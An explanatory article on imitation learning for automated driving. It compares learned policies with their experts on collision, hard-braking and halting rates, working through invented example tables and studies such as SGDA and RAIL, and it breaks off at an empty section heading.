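# Comparing a learned driving policy with its expert, one safety property at a time

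## What it means for a learned driver to match its expert

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. In automated driving, the program is a policy, now usually a neural network, that turns what a vehicle observes into steering, throttle and brake commands. The expert can be a human driver, recorded traffic on a public road, or a hand-written program that drives in a simulator. The policy trained on the expert's driving is called the learner. The idea dates from the 1980s, when ALVINN, an early neural network, mapped camera images to steering commands. Developers now use imitation learning to train both the software that drives automated vehicles and the simulated human drivers they test that software with.

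A learner can reproduce its expert's steering almost exactly and still collide, brake hard or leave the road at a different rate than the expert. Matching the expert's rates is also different from driving safely, since a learner that perfectly copies a reckless expert will drive recklessly too.

### How small errors grow

The simplest and most widely used form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which treats driving as supervised prediction. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, give its standard form. An engineer takes *N* pairs from the expert's driving, each with a state $s_i$ (what the vehicle observed) and an action $a_i$ (what the expert did), and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average error

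$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\,a_i\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(s_i)$ is the learner's action in that state and $\ell$ is a penalty for differing from the expert, often the squared difference. The formula has no term for collisions. It also averages only over states that the expert reached, and a learner driving by itself will reach others.

In a closed-loop test, the learned policy drives the car, so its own actions determine what it encounters next. If it steers slightly wide, the next camera image comes from a position the expert never occupied, the next prediction is a little worse, and the car drifts further. This is usually called compounding error.

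An informal argument in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) assumes that the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and stays lost for the rest of the drive after its first error. The first error falls at step *t* with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils the remaining $T-t+1$ of *T* steps. For a realistic step count, the small driving network in Kieto's *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), trained in a widely used driving simulator, makes 20 decisions a second, or 1,200 a minute. If a learner making decisions at that rate had $\epsilon = 0.001$, an engineer checking it against the expert's recordings would measure 99.9% accuracy, or about one wrong decision per minute of driving. When driving on its own, it would be lost for an average of 19 of the 200 steps in a ten-second drive and about 502 of the 1,200 steps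 in a one-minute drive, almost 27 times as many lost steps in six times the driving time.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a general limit of $T^2\epsilon$ on how far a learner's total cost over $T$ steps can exceed its expert's, where each step costs between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate on the expert's states. At an error rate of 0.1%, the limit for the one-minute drive is 1,440, which is more than the number of steps and so guarantees nothing. This quadratic limit applies to problems with discrete choices. For continuous control, such as steering, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites evidence that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the drive.

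Assuming that a lost car stays lost is harsh, since real cars often drift and come back. Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, teaches the learner to recover. The learner drives, the expert labels each state the learner reached with the action it would have taken, and the learner trains again on the enlarged data. The excess cost then grows only in proportion to *T*, provided that the expert could correct any single mistake at a small, fixed cost. Where recovery is impossible, the excess cost still grows quadratically, even if the learner can query the expert at any time.

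Current driving models have this problem on ordinary 90-degree turns. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 269 turns from three simulators that rebuild scenes from real driving logs, and also used NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that scores a four-second plan made from a recorded frame. Four released models planned 86 to 95% of NAVSIM's turns successfully. When they drove by themselves in the simulators, they passed between 9 and 68% of the turns, depending on the model and the simulator, while the recorded human drives passed 88 to 100%. The researchers measured the drift directly for one of the models, garage. Its plan left a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2 to 3% of frames when they placed it at the human driver's positions inside a junction, and in 12% when it drove on from its own positions.

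Comparisons across whole systems give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the prediction error of seven driving systems with their closed-loop driving scores, which combine route completion with penalties for infractions. The system with the smallest error, UniAD, had the second-lowest driving score. The rank correlation was −0.36 (p = 0.43). A comparison of only seven systems could easily miss a modest real relationship, but nobody could use prediction error to rank these systems by driving score.

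None of this makes failure certain. Kieto's network drove for hours without a collision, though with no other traffic on the road, and Kieto reports this as an observation, not a measured result. Large prediction errors can also be harmless. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that tests against recorded actions often penalise valid alternatives. For example, a learner that leaves half a metre more room than the expert did when passing a parked van is marked as making an error, even though it violates no safety property. Measuring violations requires letting the learner drive and counting them.

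### Making a property checkable

A scenario is the starting conditions for a drive: the road, the other vehicles, and their speeds and behaviour. A run is one drive by one policy in one scenario. A property is a precise condition that a run satisfies or violates.

"Does not brake abruptly" is too vague to serve as a property. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, supplies the missing precision. As *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes it, a formula starts from a measurable quantity, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and compares it with a threshold. Operators for time then state when the comparison must hold. The operator G ("globally") means at every moment of an interval, and F ("eventually") means at some moment. If *b(t)* is the braking force at time *t* as a share of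 the car's maximum, then

$$G_{[0,T]}\big(b(t)\le 0.4\big)$$

is true of a run in which braking never exceeds 40% of capacity, and false of any other run. That is the yes/no test.

The same formula has a graded version, its robustness, which is the margin by which a run satisfies or violates it:

$$\rho = 0.4-\max_t b(t)$$

A run whose braking peaks at 33% has a margin of +0.07, and one that peaks at 45% has a margin of −0.05. For a property about keeping clear of another car, the margin is the smallest distance during the run minus the required distance.

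In *Specification-Guided Data Aggregation for Semantically Aware Imitation Learning*, Shah, DeCastro and colleagues (2023) used properties of this kind for a car crossing an intersection in CARLA. They graded "avoid collisions" by the minimum distance to the other vehicle, and "do not abruptly brake" by peak braking, with the threshold at 40%. Contact with any object violates the collision property, but the graded version measures only the distance to the other vehicle, so a run that ended against a wall could violate the property and still have a large margin.

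Margins need careful design. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, formalised 19 driving objectives and scored each by how badly a run violated it. For leaving the drivable area, they added the squared distance from the road to the area of the car's outline that lies outside, because the area alone stops growing once the whole car is off the road. The wording of a rule also affects the results. When they required only the car's centre, rather than its whole outline, to stay on the correct side of the road, the ranking of two trajectories reversed or otherwise changed in 69 comparisons.

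The measured violation rate also depends on the threshold. Shah and colleagues recorded 500 runs by one expert, a network trained on two hours of human driving, and counted abrupt braking in those same runs at several thresholds. At 20% of braking capacity, just under 30% of the runs were violations. At 40%, the share was just above 20%, and at 50% it was below 10%. A claim that an expert brakes abruptly in a fifth of its runs therefore means little without the threshold, and a comparison between expert and learner has to use the same threshold for both.

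### The rates, computed on ten scenarios

The table below contains invented results for an expert and a learner in ten scenarios. A closest distance of zero means a collision, and peak braking above 40% counts as abrupt.

| Scenario | Expert: closest distance (m) | Learner: closest distance (m) | Expert: peak braking (%) | Learner: peak braking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 12 | 15 |
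| 2 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 18 | 16 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 25 | 22 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 33 | 35 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 72 | 64 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 45 | 38 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 48 | 37 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0 | 36 | 33 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.3 | 27 | 22 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 85 | 78 |

For a property *p*, let $E_i(p)$ equal 1 if the expert violates it in scenario *i* and 0 if not, and let $L_i(p)$ record the same for the learner. With *N* scenarios, the violation rates and the rate gap are

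$$V_E(p)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}E_i(p),\qquad V_L(p)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}L_i(p),\qquad \Delta(p)=V_L(p)-V_E(p)$$

Some studies count violations per kilometre instead of per run. The gap is still the learner's rate minus the expert's, so a positive gap means the learner violates the property more often.

The match rate compares the two drivers scenario by scenario. It is the share of scenarios in which both satisfy the property or both violate it:

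$$M(p)=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i: L_i(p)=E_i(p)\}$$

A conditional match rate restricts the count to scenarios where the expert had a given outcome. For scenarios where the expert violated the property, it is

$$M_{1}(p)=\frac{\#\{i: E_i(p)=1 \text{ and } L_i(p)=1\}}{\#\{i: E_i(p)=1\}}$$

and $M_0(p)$ is the same fraction with zeros in place of ones. The ten scenarios give these values:

| Measure | Collision | Abrupt braking |
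|---|---|---|
| Expert's violation rate | 2/10 = 20% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Learner's violation rate | 2/10 = 20% | 2/10 = 20% |
| Rate gap | 0 | −20 points |
| Match rate | 8/10 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Conditional match rate, expert violated | 1/2 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Conditional match rate, expert satisfied | 7/8 = 88% | 6/6 = 100% |

The collision rates are equal even though the learner crashes in scenario 8 and the expert in scenario 9, so equal rates can hide different behaviour. The match rate of 80% is less impressive than it sounds. A learner that never collided with anything would also score 80% on collisions, because the expert avoided them in eight scenarios of ten. Its conditional match rate on the expert's collisions would be zero. (Ten runs serve for arithmetic only; rare violations need many more.)

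The joint outcome of a run is the full list of properties it satisfied and violated. Two properties allow four joint outcomes, and *k* properties allow $2^k$. The joint match rate is the share of scenarios in which both drivers have the same list:

$$J=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i: L_i(p)=E_i(p)\text{ for every } p\}$$

The learner and the expert differ on braking in scenarios 6 and 7 and on collision in scenarios 8 and 9. They match on both properties in the other six scenarios, so the joint match rate is 6/10. Conditional match rates can also be computed for joint outcomes. The expert braked abruptly without colliding in scenarios 5, 6 and 7, and the learner did the same only in scenario 5, so the conditional match rate for that outcome is 1/3.

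All the braking figures depend on the threshold. At 30%, the expert and learner brake abruptly in the same six scenarios. At 50%, both do so in scenarios 5 and 10. Either threshold gives a rate gap of zero and a perfect match rate for braking. The 20-point gap exists because in scenarios 6 and 7 the expert's braking peaked slightly above 40% and the learner's slightly below. Margins show this directly, so they are worth reporting beside the yes/no counts.

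Real rate gaps can also have opposite signs for different properties. On HUGSIM, one of the simulators that Gao and colleagues used, 36% of UniAD's turns ended off the road and 5% ended in a collision that was UniAD's fault. For the recorded human drive, the figures were 0% and 12%, so the rate gaps are +36 points for leaving the road and −7 points for at-fault collisions. The collision gap may be misleading, because the human drive is a replay and cannot react to vehicles that the simulator adds.

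### Two purposes, two kinds of fault

Whether a gap of −7 or −20 points is good depends on the learner's purpose. Rahmani and colleagues distinguish between using models of a single vehicle to drive an automated vehicle and using them to simulate the human drivers around it.

A simulated driver that stands in for humans should make the mistakes humans make. Shah and colleagues consider a student driver whose errors an instructor wants to study in simulation. If the student would crash in some situation, the copy should crash there too. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately add mistakes to simulated traffic. At every moment, each simulated driver has some probability of overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. The researchers then adjust the probabilities of the different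 human errors until the mix of crash types is close to real accident statistics.

For this purpose, a rate gap in either direction is a fault, because the measured crash rate of the vehicle under test will be too low if the simulated drivers crash too seldom and too high if they crash too often. How closely individual scenarios must match depends on the use. For background traffic, the right rates and mix of crashes are probably enough. A model of a particular student also needs a high conditional match rate on that student's errors, because the instructor wants to know where they happen.

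A policy meant for the road must meet a different standard. UN News (2026) reported that UN regulations require automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act sets the level at "careful and competent" human drivers or better. The government's consultation paper on the Act's safety principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), places this above the average driver, because the average includes people who are distracted, impaired or drunk. So for collisions, a positive gap is a fault and a negative gap is usually the goal. A gap of zero is acceptable only if the expert was good enough, because a learner that matched ordinary traffic would fall short of the British standard. The consultation paper also cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, a record that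 would make a simulated driver a poor model of the human population.

Braking is harder to judge. Liu and colleagues treat both overreaction and underreaction as defects in a vehicle under test, because braking harder or earlier than other drivers expect can cause a rear-end crash, and braking too late leaves too little room. A policy might therefore avoid some collisions by braking more abruptly, or brake more gently and collide more often. Fewer hard stops count as an improvement only if collisions do not increase.

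By these standards, the learner in the ten scenarios is a flawed stand-in for its expert. It braked abruptly half as often, reproduced one of the expert's two collisions and added one of its own. It looks better as a candidate for the road, since it has no positive rate gap, and in scenarios 6 and 7 it braked more gently than the expert and still kept well over a metre clear. Scenario 8 would still worry an engineer, because the learner crashed where the expert got through with 40 centimetres to spare.

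## Matching an expert's collisions, halts and hard braking at a simulated intersection

Copying a student driver's mistakes requires recordings of those mistakes, and there are usually few. Shah and colleagues give the example of a hesitant student who keeps well away from other cars. Recordings of that student's ordinary drives contain almost nothing about what happens when another car suddenly cuts in, which is where an instructor would most want the copy to be right. Researchers can stage the cut-in in a simulator without putting a novice in a real car. Shah and colleagues' method, specification-guided data aggregation (SGDA), chooses which situations to stage. They then test whether the copy collides, halts and brakes hard in the same scenarios as the driver it copies.

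### Eight ways through an intersection

The expert has to cross a four-way intersection in CARLA while another car may rush through illegally. A scenario fixes which side the other car comes from, how far away it starts, whether it turns or goes straight, its minimum and maximum speeds, and the expert's starting distance. A simple program drives the other car and accelerates it to its maximum speed as it goes through the intersection.

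Shah and colleagues add a third property, no complete stop, to the no-collision property and the 40% limit on braking. They include it because whether a driver stops is part of how the driver handles the junction, and a good copy should do what the expert does. Stopping is not itself a fault, since it is sensible to stop for a car running the junction.

With three yes/no properties, each run has exactly one of $2^3=8$ joint outcomes. Some outcomes are much harder to produce than others. A car must brake to halt, so hard braking often comes with a halt, and a car rarely brakes hard and then keeps moving.

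### Choosing where the expert drives next

SGDA repeats a loop of four steps: train the learner, search for scenarios, select some of them, and record the expert there.

Training starts from 200 expert runs in randomly drawn scenarios, which give about 90,000 state-action pairs. The learner is a small network trained by behavioural cloning, though the loop would work with other kinds of imitation learning.

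For the search, the learner drives in 200 new scenarios. The first 100 are random. For each of the rest, the algorithm picks a joint outcome to aim for and then looks for a scenario likely to produce it. If $n_j$ is the number of runs so far that ended in outcome *j*, the value of aiming for that outcome is

$$Q_j=\max_i n_i-n_j$$

so the rarest outcomes have the highest value. If 60 runs have ended with nothing violated and three with a collision and hard braking, the values are 0 and 57. Rarity alone would be a poor guide, because the search could spend its whole budget on an outcome that this intersection can hardly produce. The algorithm therefore uses the upper confidence bound rule, a standard method for repeated choices, which adds a bonus for outcomes it has seldom tried and so turns away from those it has tried many times.

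To find a scenario that produces the chosen outcome, SGDA uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the runs so far and predicts which untried scenario would come closest to the target. The search needs the graded versions of the properties because they show how close a run came to the target, such as missing the other car by half a metre, whereas "no collision" would not. The researchers also add a reward for hitting the target in a run unlike earlier successes, so that the search does not keep finding the same crash.

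Selection cuts the 200 scenarios to 100. Each joint outcome $\varphi$ gets a weight based on the previous round, in which both drivers drove the same scenarios:

$$w_\varphi=1-\frac{M_\varphi}{N_\varphi}$$

$N_\varphi$ is the number of scenarios in which the expert, the learner or both had that outcome, and $M_\varphi$ is the number in which both did. If neither driver ever had it, the weight is 1.

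Shah and colleagues illustrate this with 20 invented scenarios and two properties, no collision and no speeding. The expert neither collided nor sped in ten scenarios, and did both in the other ten. In the first ten, the learner also did neither in eight, but collided without speeding in two. In the second ten, it did both in five and sped without colliding in five.

| Joint outcome | Either driver had it (*N*) | Both had it (*M*) | Weight | Share of total weight |
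|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision, no speeding | 10 | 8 | 0.2 | 7% |
| Collision only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 37% |
| Speeding only | 5 | 0 | 1 | 37% |
| Collision and speeding | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 19% |

The formula counts outcomes from either driver, so the learner's two collisions without speeding get full weight. A match rate conditioned on the expert's outcomes would ignore them, because the expert never collided without speeding and the denominator would be zero. However, the formula handles sample size crudely. It gives the same weight to zero matches in two scenarios, zero matches in five, and an outcome that neither driver has produced.

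The expert has not yet driven the new scenarios, so the algorithm sorts them by what the learner did. This assumes that the two drivers will disagree again on the same outcomes as in the previous round. The first round has no earlier results to use, so the algorithm picks scenarios at random from its pool.

Finally, the expert drives the 100 selected scenarios, and the learner retrains on the existing data plus these recordings. In SGDA the expert drives each scenario from start to finish, whereas in DAgger it labels states that the learner reached. SGDA trains the learner on a wider range of situations, but if the learner drifts off the expert's path in a familiar one, it still has no data on how to get back. Shah and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

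The number of joint outcomes doubles with each added property, so ten properties would give 1,024. To handle this, the researchers let the user weight the properties. In their example, a user who cares mostly about crashes gives "no collision" a weight of 0.1, which leaves 0.9 for a collision, and gives "no speeding" 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for speeding. Multiplying gives 0.54 for a collision without speeding and 0.04 for speeding without a collision, so the search focuses more on the first outcome. The main experiments had only eight outcomes and did not need this weighting.

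### The experts, the baselines and the test

Shah and colleagues used two experts and did not record any student drivers. One expert is CARLA's built-in autopilot, which they had go straight, turn left and turn right. The other is the network trained on human driving. The person it learned from used a steering wheel and pedals, with instructions to cross as quickly as possible while avoiding collisions, if possible. With this second expert, the learner imitates a network that itself imitates a person, so the match rates measure only how closely the learner matches the network. How well the network reproduced the person's own mistakes is unknown.

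The learner receives the other car's position and speed only when that car is in its line of sight. These readings include random noise, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 metres in each position coordinate. Since a metre can separate a collision from a near miss, some mismatches were probably unavoidable. The task was easier in the autopilot's turns because the autopilot steered while the learner controlled the throttle.

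SGDA competed with three other ways of choosing scenarios:

- Uniform sampling draws them at random.
- Single-specification falsification searches for scenarios in which the learner violates at least one of the three properties, no matter which.
- Individual property sampling splits the search into three and looks for violations of each property separately.

Every method used the initial 200 expert runs plus two more rounds of 100. This makes the comparison fair in terms of the expert's time, the scarcest resource when the expert is a person, but SGDA and the two targeted baselines need more simulation.

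The selection weights were tried for only two rounds and had no effect in the first, so they affected only 100 of the 400 expert runs. The search for rare outcomes ran in both rounds. Shah and colleagues did not test the two parts separately, so the search could explain much more of the results than the weights do.

For each expert and manoeuvre, the researchers recorded 500 test runs in uniformly sampled scenarios, then added runs with rare outcomes until each of the eight outcomes had at least 20 runs. Their main measure is the joint match rate, which they call outcome matching.

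### Where the copies succeeded

These are the results for the human-trained expert. The first row covers runs in which the expert violated none of the safety properties, and each percentage is the conditional match rate for its row.

| Expert's joint outcome | Expert's runs | SGDA | Individual properties | Single specification | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing violated | 197 | 94% | 96% | 97% | 95% |
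| Hard braking only | 20 | 50% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Halt only | 44 | 52% | 41% | 14% | 23% |
| Halt and hard braking | 65 | 78% | 62% | 86% | 57% |
| Collision only | 20 | 95% | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| Collision and hard braking | 20 | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Collision and halt | 94 | 80% | 61% | 79% | 66% |
| All three | 40 | 23% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The expert collided in 174 of the 500 test runs, or 35%. Even without the two collision rows at the minimum of 20, 134 collisions remain. A hurried driver will collide often when it meets a car that ignores the rules, so the intersection is a good place to study mistakes that a policy copies from its expert.

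On clean runs, the methods matched the expert almost equally often, at 94% for SGDA and 95% for uniform sampling. They differed more when something went wrong. When the expert braked hard and collided without halting, the SGDA learner did the same in nine of 20 runs (45%), and the other learners never did. A later section calculates the uncertainty for samples this small.

Multiplying each row's joint match rate by its number of runs and adding the results gives about 381 matched runs for SGDA, or 76% overall, and about 306 for uniform sampling, or 61%. A learner that never violated any property would have an overall rate of 39% on this test set. In the 303 runs where the expert violated at least one property, SGDA matched 65% and uniform sampling 39%.

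Shah and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to the less likely outcomes. This holds for the rates, but less so for the number of runs. SGDA matched roughly 75 additional runs, of which 28 come from the three rows with only 20 runs each and about 40 from the fairly common rows (halt only, halt and hard braking, collision and halt). So the advantage does not come entirely from rows with very few runs, although the overall figures would change with a different mix of scenarios.

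The single-specification learner's search was designed only to find trouble, and it kept finding the same kind. Runs in which the expert halted and braked hard without colliding supplied 53% of its training data, and clean runs supplied another 38%. The other six outcomes made up the remaining 9%, compared with 41% of SGDA's data. Consistent with this, the learner had the best score on halting with hard braking, 86%, but scored zero in three other rows.

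Yet the same learner matched 79% of the runs in which the expert collided and halted without hard braking, despite having very few examples to learn from. SGDA matched 80%. Perhaps that outcome is easy to copy, because a car that fails to react to crossing traffic will hit it and stop. If so, a high match rate on such crashes is weak evidence that the learner has picked up anything specific about its expert. The rows that require well-timed hard braking are a harder test, and even SGDA matched only 23 to 50% of those runs, except where the expert also halted and avoided a collision.

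The table records how often the learner matched each outcome but not what it did when it failed to match, which matters for comparing violation rates. The uniform learner matched none of the 40 runs with all three violations, but it could still have collided in all 40 while braking more gently. For the SGDA learner, the matched runs include about 112 with a collision and about 269 without one, and the other 119 may or may not have included a collision. Its collision rate was therefore between 22% and 46%. The expert's was 35%, so the difference could be anywhere from −12 to +11 points, and the learner's joint match rate of 76% does not show whether it collides more or less often than the expert.

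### The autopilot, and the question of luck

The same calculation for all four experiments gives these joint match rates:

| Expert and manoeuvre | SGDA | Individual properties | Single specification | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, straight | 76% | 66% | 68% | 61% |
| Autopilot, straight | 75% | 67% | 58% | 55% |
| Autopilot, left turn | 72% | 59% | 61% | 61% |
| Autopilot, right turn | 70% | 61% | 56% | 58% |

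SGDA ranks first overall every time, but it does not lead in every row. For collisions with hard braking and no halt, it matched 31% of runs going straight and 62% turning right, compared with 0% and 16% for uniform sampling. Both matched 37% turning left. When the autopilot violated all three properties on a right turn, SGDA matched 28% of runs, fewer than the single-specification learner's 39%.

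SGDA matched fewer of the autopilot's clean runs, those completed without any violation, than uniform sampling did. It matched 82% of them on left turns, against 88% for uniform sampling, and 88% on right turns, against 93%. In almost a fifth of the autopilot's clean left turns, the SGDA learner halted, braked hard or hit something. This is a fault in a stand-in for a driver, and would be more serious in a policy meant for the road. Training data is limited, so including more runs with rare outcomes leaves room for fewer ordinary ones.

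Average error on the expert's recorded actions, the usual measure of imitation, would have been a poor guide to how often the learners matched the expert's outcomes. SGDA had the lowest error in each experiment, but on left turns its error was only slightly below that of uniform sampling, 0.066 against 0.068, while their match rates differed by 11 points. With the autopilot going straight, the individual-properties learner had a larger error than the uniform one, 0.057 against 0.049, but matched 67% of outcomes against 55%. The researchers also compared whole paths using dynamic time warping, which aligns two drives in time before measuring how far apart they are. SGDA's learners stayed closest to the expert by that measure too.

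The paper mentions no repeated training runs. Each percentage comes from a single learner, and retraining it from a different random start or on a different draw of scenarios could change the percentages by an unknown amount. Having four experiments partly makes up for this. If all four methods were equally good and the experiments were independent, SGDA would come first in every experiment with probability $(1/4)^4$, or 1 in 256. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the overall ranking, but it could well explain a difference of a few points in a single row.

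### Raising the braking threshold

The threshold of 40% of braking capacity for hard braking is arbitrary, so Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the human-trained expert at several thresholds between 20% and 50%. They kept the other two properties fixed and did not add extra cases of rare outcomes to the 500 test runs. They computed the conditional match rate for braking alone, over the runs in which the expert braked harder than the threshold.

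SGDA's match rate barely changed between thresholds of 20% and 40%, where the expert still braked too hard in more than a fifth of its runs. At 50%, the expert braked too hard in fewer than 10% of its runs, and the match rates of both SGDA and uniform sampling fell steeply, though SGDA's remained higher.

The researchers conclude that SGDA performs worse once violations become rare enough, and they expect a larger pool of scenarios and more rounds to help. Scarce training examples could plausibly explain the problem. A random draw of 200 expert runs would include more than 40 examples of hard braking at a violation rate just above 20%, but fewer than 20 at a rate below 10%.

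But raising the threshold also leaves fewer violations in the test set. The match rate is calculated from more than 100 expert violations at the 40% threshold and fewer than 50 at the 50% threshold. If the true match rate were one half, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points with 100 violations and 7 with 50, before counting any variation between training runs. Both learners are also tested on the same few dozen hard stops, so an unusually difficult set would lower both match rates. Noise of that size probably does not explain a steep fall by itself, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of too few training examples from the effect of too few test violations, because both numbers shrink each time the threshold rises.

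The braking itself may also be harder to copy at the higher threshold. Shah and colleagues noticed that the expert braked very hard only for a few moments at the start and then eased off, and the learners struggled to reproduce the spike. A learner whose peaks were always five percentage points too low would fail every run in which the expert peaked between 50% and 55%, however many examples it had seen. Reporting the margins would show whether the failures were near misses or whether the learner had not braked at all.

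Two further experiments would distinguish between the explanations. The first would test the same trained learners on a test set with added hard stops, as the researchers did for their main results. If the match rate stayed low on several hundred violations, a noisy test could not be the cause. The second would hold the threshold and test set constant and vary only the number of hard stops in the training data, training several learners at each level.

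### What came after 2023

Later researchers have worked on parts of this problem, though not always starting from Shah and colleagues' paper. In *Counter-Example Guided Imitation Learning of Feedback Controllers from Temporal Logic Specifications*, Dang, Donzé and colleagues (2024) use a similar loop without citing that paper. They search for runs in which the learner violates a temporal-logic requirement, have the expert take over from states along those runs, and retrain. Because the expert starts from states the learner reached, their method is closer to DAgger than SGDA is. They apply it to a simulated flying robot. Their expert is a slow controller that plans ahead, and they want to replace it with a fast network.

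Dang and colleagues compare the learner with its expert in a way that would suit the braking problem. Instead of using a single threshold, they vary several, such as how close to its target the robot must settle and how soon. They map the combinations of thresholds that each controller fails to meet, then divide the volume of the learner's failing region by that of the expert's. The ratio was 2.12 after the first round of training and 1.25 after the fifth. A ratio of 1 would mean that the regions are equally large, though they could still cover different combinations. They count a smaller ratio as better because they assume that the expert meets the basic requirement and would welcome a learner that outperforms it.

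*Computational Teaching for Driving via Multi-Task Imitation Learning* (Gopinath, Cui and colleagues, 2024) also models a student driver. Jonathan DeCastro and Guy Rosman worked on both this paper and SGDA, but the newer paper does not cite the earlier one either. It describes an automated coach for racetrack driving, trained partly on about seven hours of professional instruction given to 14 students. The coach's network learns to predict the instructor's next command, the student's next movements and the student's skill level. Modelling the student helped a little, raising the network's score on the instructor's commands from 75.8% to 77.8%. In a small simulator study, the seven people it coached kept within the track limits better than the eight who practised alone. Gopinath and colleagues did not test whether the predicted student runs wide where the real one does, which is the question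 SGDA's outcome matching was designed to answer.

Training on deliberately difficult scenarios has become common for policies meant to drive well. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for automated vehicles, describes a group of recent methods that generate dangerous traffic and train the policy on it, and notes that all of them learn from the failures of the policy being trained. SGDA instead compares the policy with its expert. If both crash in a scenario, SGDA counts a match and gives that kind of crash less weight in the next round, whereas the other methods would treat the policy's crash as a failure to fix.

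## Comparing learned highway drivers with recorded traffic on braking, collisions and leaving the road

Some researchers treat crashes as failures to fix even when they are training a learner to imitate people. In *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (2019), Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues trained simulated drivers on recordings of a Los Angeles highway and penalised them for colliding, leaving the road and braking hard. They wanted traffic realistic enough to test automated vehicles in. Their paper is an early example of comparing learned drivers with human data separately for each kind of undesirable event. It compares only overall rates, whereas Shah and colleagues check whether the learner and the human violate a property in the same scenario.

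### Learning from a critic

Unlike behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation lets the learner drive in a simulator during training, so it also practises in states that the human never reached. The recordings don't show what a human would do in those states, so a second network, the critic, scores the learner's actions. It is given pairs of observations and actions, half from the recordings and half from the learner, and learns to tell the two sources apart. The learner adjusts its driving by trial and error to get scores closer to those of human driving. The two networks train in alternation.

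Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, used this method, known as GAIL, to train a policy that drove one highway car at a time, with recorded traffic replayed around it. The policy performed poorly when it drove many cars at once, because each car's small errors disturbed its neighbours, which then behaved unlike the traffic in training. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, addressed this with PS-GAIL, which trains one shared policy to drive many cars together. They added ten cars every 200 training rounds and finished with 100.

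The 2019 method, reward-augmented imitation learning (RAIL), adds penalties to PS-GAIL:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{E}[D(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[D(s,a)]+r\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathbf{1}_U(s,a)]$$

Here $D(s,a)$ is the critic's score for action *a* in state *s*, and $\mathbb{E}_E$ and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ are averages over human and learned driving. The critic is trained to widen the difference between the first two terms, and the learner is trained to close it. In the last term, $\mathbf{1}_U$ equals 1 when the learner does something undesirable, and *r* is the size of the penalty. This penalty does not depend on how often humans do the same thing, so the learner is penalized for every hard stop, including those a human would have made.

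### What counted as an event

The researchers tried a binary penalty, which applies only once an event occurs, and a smooth one, which starts earlier and grows. They chose the penalty sizes after searching values from 0 to 5,000.

| Event | Definition | Binary penalty | Smooth penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Distance to another vehicle is zero | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Off-road driving | At least 0.1 m beyond the road edge | 2,000 | Rises to 1,000, starting 0.5 m inside the edge |
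| Hard braking | Deceleration of 3 m/s² or more | 1,000 | Rises to 500, starting at 2 m/s² |

If several events happen at once, only the largest penalty applies. The smooth version gives the learner a signal before it makes a mistake, but it also penalizes driving that involves no violation. Braking at 2.5 m/s² incurs a penalty of 250, although human drivers may brake that hard routinely in heavy traffic.

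The threshold for a penalty can differ from the threshold for counting a violation. In 2018, Bhattacharyya and colleagues counted a car as off the road only when it was more than a metre past the edge. If they kept that rule in 2019, when they reused the same simulator, a car half a metre over the edge incurred the full penalty in training but did not add to the off-road rate. Kuefler and colleagues report the share of runs with a collision, whereas the 2018 paper divides the number of times a condition held by the number of instances checked, so the two papers' collision rates are not directly comparable.

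The human data come from NGSIM, a US government project that filmed traffic in 2005 and 2006. The recordings used for RAIL cover 45 minutes on about 640 metres of US Highway 101, at ten frames a second. Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained on the first 15 minutes and tested on the other 30. Traffic went from free-flowing to fully congested during the recordings, so the learned drivers probably faced denser traffic in the test than in training.

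Each run lasted 20 seconds and started from a recorded frame in which learned drivers replaced 100 of the vehicles, giving about 33 minutes of learned driving per run. The researchers trained three policies for each setting and kept the one that performed best over 10,000 runs in the training environment. The results for each setting therefore come from a single learner, as in Shah and colleagues' study.

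### Lower rates and closer rates

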